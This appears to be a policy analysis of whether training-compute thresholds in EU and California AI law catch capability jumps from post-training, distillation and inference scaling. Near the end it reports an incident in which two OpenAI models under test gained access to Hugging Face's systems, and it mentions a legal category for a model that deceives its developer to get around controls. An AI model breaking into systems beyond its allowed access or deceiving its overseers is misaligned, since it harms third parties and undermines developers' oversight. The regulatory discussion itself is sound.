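Distillation improves a "student" model, usually a smaller one, by training it on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. In one case that Davidson and colleagues examined, a small model trained on a larger model's detailed explanations gained about 10-fold for an extra 2.5% of its own training compute. The teacher's compute can be much larger than the student's, but most of it is not counted toward the student's total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count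 the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, unless those answers are publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It then has Llama 3.1 405B write 500 billion tokens of worked answers, using 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and trains its own model on them, using another 2 × 10^23. The total is 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold. The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama does not count towards this total.

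In ordinary distillation, a model trained to imitate another rarely surpasses it, so the method mostly spreads an ability that already exists. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a variant that could advance the frontier. The developer lets a model work on problems for a long time, trains a new model to give equally good answers quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. It started with a random network and played 29 million games against itself in 40 days, using a search through possible moves to improve on the network's initial choices. It finished far above the best human players, and its network played at a professional level even without the search. As of October 2025, no laboratory was known to have made this work for language models, and Ord acknowledges that the gains might soon run out.

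Ord worries that a company could keep improving a model this way in private, because European oversight applies only to models on the market. The Commission has narrowed that gap a little by treating a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. A model used only for the company's own research might still not be covered.

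Tools and agent software can add capability without changing the model's weights. An agent program runs the model in a loop, divides a task into parts, stores notes and lets the model try again after a failure. On a programming test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with one such program beat GPT-4 with only a few solved examples to help it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train. The program needed no training, but it used about 80 times as much inference compute per problem.

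Caputo notes a related weakness in the EU's AI Act, which sets its thresholds for "models" even though the systems and agents built around them may become the larger source of risk. Anyone with access to a model can build such a system or agent, so a jump in capability may not come from the company that filed the notice.

| Method | What changes | Rough cost relative to pre-training | Included in the FLOP total? |
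|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The weights | Usually under 1%, sometimes 10% | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | The weights | From under 1% to over 100% | Yes |
| Distillation | A second model's weights | About 2.5% in one case | Partly, without the teacher's training |
| Tools and agent software | The software around the model | Nothing, or about 0.1% for fine-tuning | Only the fine-tuning |

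### Reinforcement learning's growing share

Reinforcement learning is the only method on this list that now uses enough compute to affect the total. InstructGPT's extra training in 2022 took about 10^21 FLOP, or 0.3% of its total training compute. In 2025, Ord writes, xAI reportedly used roughly 10^26 FLOP on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4, about as much as on pre-training and 100,000 times as much as InstructGPT's extra training. Two models from different companies aren't enough to establish a growth rate for the industry, but they indicate how small the starting point was.

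Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed that reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 took more compute than pre-training the base model had, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Cursor had scaled up the reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base. Digital Applied concludes that post-training now takes more compute than pre-training at the frontier laboratories in general. A single coding model is weak evidence for that, since its base may have been much smaller than a frontier model.

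Companies rarely publish how they divide compute between the main training run and later training, so nobody outside them has a reliable average for 2026. Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026) that major capability gains were coming from more reinforcement learning and that the laboratories were concentrating on scaling it. Epoch AI considers the data limited on how performance grows with reinforcement learning compute.

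If the growth continues, post-training will again make a noticeable difference to the compute count, but only late. The table starts with a base model pre-trained using 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the American threshold, and multiplies the reinforcement learning compute by ten in each row.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Total (FLOP) | Rise in the total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
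| 1% | 5.05 × 10^25 | |
| 10% | 5.5 × 10^25 | 9% |
| 100% | 1.0 × 10^26 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 5.5 × 10^26 | 450% |

If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves the model by about the same amount, as is roughly true of pre-training, then going from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute would help as much as either of the later steps while adding only 9% to the total. A developer could get most of the gains that require little compute before the total came near 10^26. Each further step would be hard to miss, because it would multiply total training compute. Developers can't keep increasing reinforcement learning tenfold for long once it uses as much compute as pre-training, so its growth will have to slow to the pace at which they can add chips.

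Ord suspects that reinforcement learning is already a poor use of compute at this scale. Grok 4 does not seem to have improved much for its 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI replies that developers have probably made the method considerably more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models. Either possibility would make compute notices less reliable. If Ord is right, some developers will cross a threshold by using a lot of compute on reinforcement learning but gain little capability, causing false alarms. If Epoch AI is right, developers will get the same gains from less compute and may stay below the threshold.

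The FLOP total also understates how much of a developer's hardware goes into reinforcement learning. Chips sit idle more when they generate text, as they do in reinforcement learning, than when they process a large batch of training data. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their theoretical speed in pre-training and only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, a chip performs half as many operations per day in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. A developer that splits its chip time evenly between the two stages would therefore report only a third of its FLOP as reinforcement learning.

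### How the law adds up a model's compute

Caputo warned in early 2025 that regulators would have to interpret "cumulative compute" very broadly to cover reasoning models. California's legislators avoided this problem in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) by explicitly counting compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

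SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a separate covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California State Assembly. Under SB 53, even a small round of training counts if it takes the running total past 10^26 operations.

A developer that crosses that line still does not have to notify California, so the state may first learn of an improvement from the public report on a new or "substantially modified" model. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial, so each sets its own test and could base it on abilities rather than compute.

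The European Commission also uses a running total. Its guidelines tell providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 private samples of training data and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. It also has to count the compute used to produce any existing weights it merges into the model. It may leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and training reward models, separate models that score attempts during reinforcement learning.

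Providers may use any estimation method that they believe is accurate to within 30%. A provider that estimates its total at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25 and still not have to send a notice. For a model close to the threshold, this margin is larger than the compute used in many rounds of post-training. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

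The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run begins as part of the same model, whatever each version is called. If the provider's first estimate of training compute is below 10^25 FLOP, it must keep monitoring the total for as long as the model exists. If later training takes the total past that threshold, the usual two-week notice deadline applies.

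When another company modifies the model, the European Commission normally considers that company the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as an exceptional case. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the original model is classified as posing systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier that exceeds the threshold must send its own notice.

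The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute on a larger model. It concedes that few modifications may be large enough today and calls the rule mainly forward-looking. Reinforcement learning on the scale of Composer 1.5 would easily meet the threshold if the base model belonged to another company. Toolformer's fine-tuning, which produced a 20-fold gain on some tests, used only about 1/500 of the compute needed to meet it.

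California's SB 53 is less clear about outsiders who modify a model. A model's compute total includes the original training run, but the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A startup that uses a little compute to modify somebody else's frontier model probably falls outside that definition.

### A base model just below the line

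An invented example shows how a running total of training compute can pass the threshold at the wrong moment. A developer pre-trains a base model with 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP, 10% below the American threshold, and releases it in January as Alder. It then improves the model with three rounds of reinforcement learning, each starting from the previous version, and gives every release a new name. The last column shows the share of tasks each version completes on a difficult hacking test.

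| Release | Month | Compute added (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) | Hacking test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | January | 9.0 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 | 10% |
| Birch | April | 2 × 10^24 | 9.2 × 10^25 | 15% |
| Cedar | July | 5 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^25 | 60% |
| Damson | November | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.07 × 10^26 | 65% |

The jump in capability occurs with Cedar, which stays below the threshold of 10^26. The compute total passes that threshold three tenths of the way through Damson's training. If that round lasts for 30 days from October 1, it does so around October 10, about three months after Cedar's release. Officials who received a notice then would record a miss for Cedar and a false alarm for Damson.

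A duty to report planned training would help only if the developer planned far enough ahead. If it decided on the Damson round in August, its notice would still come after Cedar. If it had decided on all three rounds before it trained Alder, the notice would be due before the first release. Officials would then have more than six months' warning of Cedar, but they could not tell from the notice that the jump would come in July rather than April or November.

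The same notice system would look excellent with slightly different numbers. If the Cedar round had taken 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the total would have passed the threshold during that round, and the notice would have come just before the jump. The timing depends on how close the base model was to the threshold and how much compute each round used, neither of which has much to do with when the model learns to break into computers.

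The developer could also train each new version directly from Alder instead of from the version before. Birch would then have a total of 9.2 × 10^25, Cedar 9.5 × 10^25 and Damson exactly 10^26, which does not exceed the threshold. California's wording seems to apply to each line of descent separately, so none of the four would be a frontier model. The Commission has a broad idea of what counts as a single model and might add the branches together, but its guidelines do not cover this case. The same example applies to the European threshold if every compute figure is divided by ten.

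### One notice and several jumps

The opposite can happen with a base model well above the notice threshold. Suppose a company sends a notice in January about a model that will take 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It releases the model in June, and testers find nothing unusual. In October, a round of reinforcement learning with 3 × 10^24 FLOP makes the model far better at finding flaws in software. The following March, another round of the same size brings a similar jump in its ability to plan biology experiments.

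Each round adds 1% to the original figure. The Commission asks for compute to two significant figures, and at that precision the total after the October jump is still 3.0 × 10^26. The provider would not have to send a second notice in any case, because it has already reported the model and the later versions are legally the same model. It must keep assessing and reducing the model's risks throughout its life, so it should discover the new abilities itself. But the guidelines require a notice only when a model reaches the threshold or another company makes a sufficiently large modification to it.

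Cases of this kind are hard to confirm from outside the company. Digital Applied credits post-training for the improvement from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic's score on a test of real programming problems rose from 80.8% to 87.6%. If the two models share a base model, a single notice would have covered both, though the rise is too small to call a jump.

Whether the January notice succeeded depends on how long officials consider it valid. If it covers only the June release, it counts as one false alarm and two misses. If it covers every later version, it counts as two hits, with lead times of nearly nine and fourteen months. But officials can't use a warning that stays in force for a model's whole life to decide when to act.

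The old notice is more useful for deciding which base models to keep testing, and the list of those models is growing. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the European threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. If an office had 30 base models on file and each was improved three times a year, it would have 90 new versions to examine every year, and it could not tell from the original compute figures which to examine first.

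## Capability gained by spending more compute when a model is used

The ability of a single version of a model depends partly on how much compute is used to run it. A user can run it for a few hundred tokens on a problem or a few billion, and on a hard problem the results can differ as much as those of two separately trained models. The training FLOP total in the developer's notice is the same in both cases.

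### Ways to buy performance

The simplest way to gain capability by spending more compute when a model is used is to let it reason for longer before it answers. A language model can read what it has already written, so a long chain of reasoning lets it break a problem into steps, notice a mistake and try another route. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling. In parallel scaling, the model makes many separate attempts and a person or a program selects one. A majority vote picks the most common answer, which helps only if the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. If a program can check the attempts, it can pick the best one even if nearly all the others are wrong.

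With a reliable checker, making N attempts instead of one raises the chance of success from p to 1 − (1 − p)^N, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

In the middle row, a tester who makes 100 attempts has a 99% chance of seeing no success, and may well report that the model lacks the ability. Someone who pays for 10,000 attempts will probably succeed. Making many attempts works well when results are easy to check, as they are for a hacker whose program either breaks into the system or doesn't, or a mathematician with software that checks proofs. It works badly for planning a biology experiment, where checking each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory.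 Real attempts also aren't independent, and a model that is missing a necessary idea may fail all 10,000 times.

Search combines the sequential and parallel methods. The model proposes several next steps, a program scores the partial results, and the most promising ones get more compute. Game programs used search long before language models did. IBM's Deep Blue examined more than 100 million chess positions a second, while DeepMind's AlphaGo examined far fewer Go positions because its trained networks picked out the moves worth considering.

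AlphaGo Zero, its successor, shows unusually cleanly how much search adds to a trained network. Ord gives its estimated rating on the Elo scale, which chess and Go players use, as 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. Go suits search especially well because a program can simulate every move exactly and always determine who has won.

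A team of agents can use all of these methods at once. Many copies of a model work on parts of a problem, try different approaches, and send each other results to check or build on.

### The exchange rate with training

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) was the first systematic account of how far inference compute can replace training compute. Its rule of thumb, which Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats, is that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of training compute. This requires one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. Combining techniques could increase the saving to two or three orders of magnitude.

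Developers can also spend more on training a model to make it cheaper to run, by training a smaller model on more text than the balanced ratio suggests. Companies with many users have good reason to do this. Villalobos and Atkinson concluded in 2023 that companies probably had more capable versions of their released models but kept them back because they cost more to run.

In the newest measurement, Ruiloba Portilla (2026, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*) compared public test results for models with different amounts of training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while the best trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ 14-fold, which is about 1.2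 orders of magnitude.

Counting tokens also exaggerates the difference in compute, because a smaller model performs fewer operations per token. If both groups of models were trained at the balanced ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the smaller ones would have about a third as many parameters, and the 14-fold difference in tokens would be about a 4.5-fold difference in FLOP. The figures are rough because they rely on outside estimates of training compute and mix older models with newer ones.

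Even at the higher figure of 1.4, the exchange is attractive for some users. Suppose a developer can train a balanced model with either 913 billion or 289 billion parameters. The larger model solves a certain kind of hard task with 10,000 tokens, and the smaller one needs about 25 times as many (10^1.4).

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^26 | 10^25 |
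| Tokens per task | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| Inference compute per task (FLOP) | 1.8 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^17 |

The smaller model takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP less to train but uses about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP more per task, so the extra use cancels the training saving after about 700 million tasks. A company with hundreds of millions of customers would soon reach that number and should train the larger model. Someone with only 1,000 tasks would use an extra 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP by choosing the smaller model, little more than a millionth of the training saving.

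This is a problem for governments because many of the uses they fear involve few tasks. An intruder may want to break into only one power company. Ord makes the same point about people seeking information on chemical or biological weapons, who want very good answers to a small number of questions. Such users can get the quality they need from more models than a business that needs the same quality millions of times a day can.

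Ord also suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much inference compute. This is close to the other estimates, in which replacing each order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute, or about 16,000 times as much for three. But the exchange may not hold over so wide a range. Ord acknowledges that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* says the exchange works only within a limited span.

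Engineers can extend the range over which extra compute improves a model's results. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns in models from every half-year studied, but the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally rose over time.

### Where reasoning models get their gains

Reasoning models improve in two ways that are easy to confuse. Reinforcement learning makes them better at reasoning, and they also reason for much longer. Ord tried to separate the two effects, mostly using OpenAI's published charts of its models' scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students.

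| Increase in compute | Approximate change in AIME score |
|---|---|
| 100 times more inference, o1 | 20% to 80% |
| 100 times more reinforcement learning, o1 | 33% to 66% |
| 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, o1 to o3 | 26% to 88% |

By these figures, ten times more reinforcement learning helps about as much as letting the model reason three times as long. In the first reasoning models, reinforcement learning added only about 1% to training compute. It improved answers somewhat even when the model wrote no more than before, but the bigger gain came from teaching the model to make good use of about 30 times as much reasoning. The extra training is done once, while the longer reasoning takes more compute for every question.

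Ord estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more pre-training compute would take roughly 1,000 times more for inference, or a million times more for reinforcement learning. The inference estimate works out to 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of pre-training, close to Ruiloba Portilla's figure.

The split is approximate, because OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the axes of the o1 charts and Ord had to infer the scale from the spacing. The evidence also comes mainly from mathematics and similar subjects. Dividing the credit is partly an accounting choice, because if a model can't use long reasoning productively without reinforcement learning, the larger part of the gain depends on both. For a compute notice, timing matters more than how the credit is divided, since the compute that produces most of the improvement is used after the counted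 training and never enters the FLOP total.

A more serious objection to treating gains from training and gains from inference as separate is that the output of inference can become training data. An ability that needed 30 times the usual inference compute in one model can then become part of the next model's ordinary performance. AlphaGo Zero learned by repeated distillation of this kind, going through about 1,160 rounds before it stopped improving. According to reports that Ord cites, OpenAI may have trained o3 partly on the output of o1.

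Ruiloba Portilla finds this possibility harder to dismiss than the first kind of gain. Long reasoning is getting cheaper to generate, partly because developers are making models smaller. Models have shrunk by about 42% a year relative to the balanced size for their training compute. Public data can't show whether companies have a self-reinforcing loop of this kind running.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

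A recent example of using a lot of compute on one question is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On September 8, 2026, the company published a proof that solutions of the equations can develop within a finite time a singularity, a point where a quantity such as speed becomes infinite. Metz reported in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* that 10,000 AI agents had done the work.

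OpenAI says, in an account quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, that it launched the effort on September 1 after hearing rumors that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes and produced about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

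The number of operations was probably small compared with training. OpenAI has not said how large the model is, but if it uses a trillion parameters for each token, 130 billion tokens would take about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1/400 of the American threshold. The agents also had to read one another's messages. If they read ten tokens for each one they wrote, and the system processed every token from scratch, the total would be about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, still under 3% of the threshold.

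Under the same assumption, if OpenAI trained a model of that size on all 130 billion tokens of the agents' output, the training would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Even if the company also counted the compute used to generate the tokens, a training total of 10^26 FLOP would rise by about 1%.

It is not publicly known how much of the result came from the model and how much from the scale of its use. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", and the company says this improvement was one reason it made the attempt. But the attempt was also unusually large. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would need 41 years to produce as much text.

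To tell whether the jump came from training or from the compute used to run the model, OpenAI would have to give the problem to the new model with a handful of agents and to an older model with 10,000. If the older model succeeded, the jump came mainly from running more agents. If the older model failed and the new one succeeded, the jump came mainly from training. If both failed, the result needed both the new model and the large number of agents, and it would make little sense to divide the credit between them.

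The model already existed on September 1, and the agents reached their result on September 5. An official might have received a notice about the model's training run months earlier, if the run was large enough to require one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that the model was not available to the public, so no release prompted an official to look at it again. In that last week, only the company's internal decision to start the agents could have served as a warning.

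### More chips, same weights

A model can also become more capable in practice because its owner gets more or better chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates for Epoch AI that the amount of agent work the world's AI chips can do grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' total computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips run agents much faster than their raw arithmetic speed would suggest, so a count of operations per second understates the growth.

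Suppose a company has enough computing capacity for 100 attempts at a hacking task on which its model succeeds once in 10,000 tries. If its capacity grows at the rate Li measured, and it devotes the same share of its chips to the task, it can make 460 attempts after a year and about 9,700 after three. Its chance of at least one success rises from 1% to 62% over those three years without any change to the model. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow, so the rise might take longer. A single company's chance could also rise much faster, because a new data center can multiply its capacity in a few weeks.

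If a developer used a full year's growth in capacity to give every task more tokens, the gain at Ruiloba Portilla's rate would match that from about tripling training compute. That is not far below the fourfold yearly growth in training compute that Heim and Koessler estimated. In practice, much of the new capacity goes to more users and tasks, so the gain on each task is smaller. But a developer can move capacity back to a few hard problems at any time.

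There will be plenty of computing capacity to move. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. A team of 10,000 agents would use at most a thousandth of that capacity. Spending inside the laboratories is rising even faster than the supply of chips. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values the researchers' use of these agents at the prices outside customers pay. If it keeps doubling roughly every month, that use would grow tenfold in a little over three months, although much of the growth presumably comes from using agents for more jobs rather than spending more on each one.

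Officials would find inference harder to monitor than a training run. Ord notes that a developer benefits from keeping a large training run in one place but can spread inference across many data centers. *Beyond Training* adds that a cloud company can identify a customer who books a cluster for months, whereas inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, many of them sent by other programs.

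### Existing rules on inference

*Beyond Training* examined the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code for frontier AI in September 2026, and found that all three start from training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. The newer American state laws also use training compute to define which models they cover. A developer that has given notice of its model can therefore increase the compute it uses per task ten-thousandfold without telling anyone.

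Besides counting the compute used to generate private training data, the European rules address inference in one place, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which spells out what the Act requires for the most advanced models. Ord notes that, under the code, developers are to account for inference compute when they assess risk. A careful developer should therefore learn what its model can do with a lot of inference compute. But it has to guess how much a determined user will apply in two years, and it has no separate duty to give notice when inference compute reaches that level. Some people have proposed reports that break compute down by use, which would close part of this gap.

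Running a model with much more compute than usual can also show officials abilities early, while they are still too expensive for most people to use. If a result takes 100 times the usual compute, the same chips can produce only a hundredth as many results, so the ability spreads slowly at first. Ord suggests that the first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people, which would leave time for demonstrations to policymakers and for safety research. An agency that paid to test a model this way would learn far more than it could from a training-compute total, but a compute notice could help it decide which model to test.

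### How far training still sets the limit

Supporters of training thresholds reasonably reply that extra inference can't turn a weak model into a strong one, and that few people can pay for very large amounts of it. They conclude that training compute still shows who can reach the frontier.

Ruiloba Portilla's data support the first half of this reply. At any given number of tokens, models with more training compute scored higher, and the best results required a lot of both. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a fairer comparison, because they were released on the same day and probably differ little in method. The larger model took nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every reasoning setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, its score also rose about five times as much for the same proportional increase in tokens. The smaller model gained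 more on tau2-bench, which tests how well a model handles customer-service requests. The larger model tended to have the advantage on harder tests, and most of the tasks that worry governments are hard.

The scores come from ordinary runs of each test, and Ruiloba Portilla notes that they don't capture repeated attempts with filtering. This is an important gap because that method is the best suited to hacking and proofs. There is also some reason for caution about the source. Ruiloba Portilla began the work expecting that training compute would still matter, and did it in a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

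Cost is a weaker limit. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that demand for tokens will outgrow supply and drive up the price of the best models, which would keep most people from running thousands of agents. But a few million dollars is not much for a government or a large company. It is about what Heim and Koessler estimated it would cost to rent the chips for a training run at the European threshold.

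The price of a given result also falls quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on one broad set of tests has fallen about 73-fold a year. A weighted average that leaves out one group of results, which the very expensive o1 distorts, gives 27-fold. At these rates, a $5 million project would cost about $70,000 to $190,000 a year later. A problem as hard as Navier–Stokes may not follow a trend measured on standard tests, and part of the fall in cost comes from newly trained models. Still, a limit that depends on high prices won't remain effective for long.

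The reply therefore works for a compute threshold used as a filter, provided that officials leave a margin. If running a model with much more compute improves its performance on some tasks as much as 10 to 100 times more training compute would, a filter meant to catch every model that can perform like a 10^26 FLOP model has to start at 10^25 or even 10^24 FLOP. That lower threshold would cover many more models, most of which nobody will ever run with so much compute.

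Training compute may show which companies could solve a problem like Navier–Stokes, but it doesn't show when they will try. A company that already has the model and the chips can decide to try and have the answer within days, without a new training run.

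## Frontier advances below the line and large runs without a jump

Most of the models in this section were released before their developers had to file compute notices, so the test is hypothetical. We consider which capability jumps officials would have heard about beforehand if a notice had been due whenever a model's training passed 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and how many notices would have been followed by no jump. The answer depends on compute figures that vary widely in quality. A few developers published enough for outsiders to calculate the total, but the companies with the largest runs mostly published nothing.

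### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It had made the model by applying reinforcement learning to an existing base model, V3, whose compute is easy to check. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training. Reaching that total would have required each chip to sustain 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible speed for the Nvidia chips it used. Epoch AI's estimate for R1, 4 × 10^24 FLOP, allows for the later training. R1 would reach the European threshold only if the true total were 2.5 times that estimate, and the American threshold only if it were 25 times. The true total may be somewhat higher than the estimate, for example if DeepSeek used other models to write training data, but probably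 not 2.5 times higher.

It is harder to settle whether R1 was a jump than how much compute it used. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics contest and 71.5% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, against 79.2% and 75.7% for OpenAI's o1 in DeepSeek's own comparison. OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier, so R1 did not raise the level of the best AI systems. But DeepSeek let anyone download the weights. A government worried about reasoning models that run outside any company's supervision would have counted R1, in January 2025, as the first capable one, and would have received no notice of it under either threshold.

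DeepSeek then passed the ability on to smaller models, using almost no compute, by training them on R1's answers. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on AIME. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output can be enough for this kind of distillation. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1/130,000 of the American threshold. The smaller models did not gain all of R1's ability, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9%.

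### A biology model far below every threshold

Specialized models can need far less compute than this. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, for about 11 days on 128 processor cores. At full theoretical speed, those cores could have performed about 7.5 × 10^21 operations in that time, less than a thousandth of the European threshold. The real figure is probably less than half that, since no training run keeps its processors fully busy.

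In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organizers regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. Biologists had worked on the problem for half a century, and few people would deny that the result was a jump. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing the model within seven months of its release.

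AlphaFold 2 fell below even the 2023 American order's special threshold for biology, 10^23 operations, by a factor of at least 13. That threshold would have covered some later models, such as the protein model ESM3, for which the company EvolutionaryScale reported 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP in 2024. The European and Californian rules would not have covered AlphaFold 2 at any threshold, because they apply to general-purpose or broadly capable models. Predicting a protein's shape is only a small part of what somebody would need to cause harm with it, so AlphaFold 2 is a poor example of danger, but its compute did not reflect its importance to biology.

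### What Anthropic disclosed

Sam McCandlish's post about Anthropic's 2026 models matters more for the general-purpose models that legislators wanted the thresholds to catch. He writes that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, that some took considerably less, and that some "have pushed the frontier of capabilities". IT之家 reports his explanation that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, and that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used.

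The post gives no total for any model and does not explain how Anthropic counts compute. McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. If so, no model stayed below 10^26 only because Anthropic left out its reinforcement learning. It remains unclear whether Anthropic counts the compute that one model uses to write training data for another. The European guidelines would include that compute if the data were private.

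Outsiders also can't tell which models McCandlish meant. "Most" allows for a few larger ones, and "pushed the frontier" could describe a modest improvement or a large one. Anthropic's best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on its version of the Capabilities Index, so a new model could take the lead by two points and still be on trend. The disclosure therefore shows that the frontier advanced below the American threshold, but not that a jump happened there.

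Even so, this is unusually good evidence because it comes from the company that did the training. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing it would help competitors. Anthropic has an interest in appearing efficient and was already asking for a lower threshold, but a false claim about its training totals would be risky because regulators may one day audit the company.

The disclosure also shows a gap in the law that California's legislators did not quite foresee. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). But Anthropic is one of the largest developers, and some of the models in question were at the frontier. SB 53 does not require a transparency report when these models are released.

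### Why the Hugging Face incident fell outside California's law

In July 2026, two OpenAI models under test gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had already released one of them to the public. SB 53 had been in force for six months. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the law, according to Mission Local. The public learned of the incident from OpenAI and outside investigators.

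Snow's "threshold" could mean the amount of compute or the amount of harm. IT之家 reports that McCandlish blamed the compute threshold. But McCandlish said that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training figures, and OpenAI has not published the compute of either model. One or both models may have fallen below the 10^26 line, but there is no public evidence that either did.

Even if both models had taken 10^27 operations to train, the law's definition of harm would not have required OpenAI to report the intrusion. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the same hearing, summarizes reportable incidents as those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage near that scale from the intrusion.

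The statute has one further category that requires no injury. It covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers might argue about whether the July events fit, and the model's training compute would matter because the category applies only to models above 10^26.

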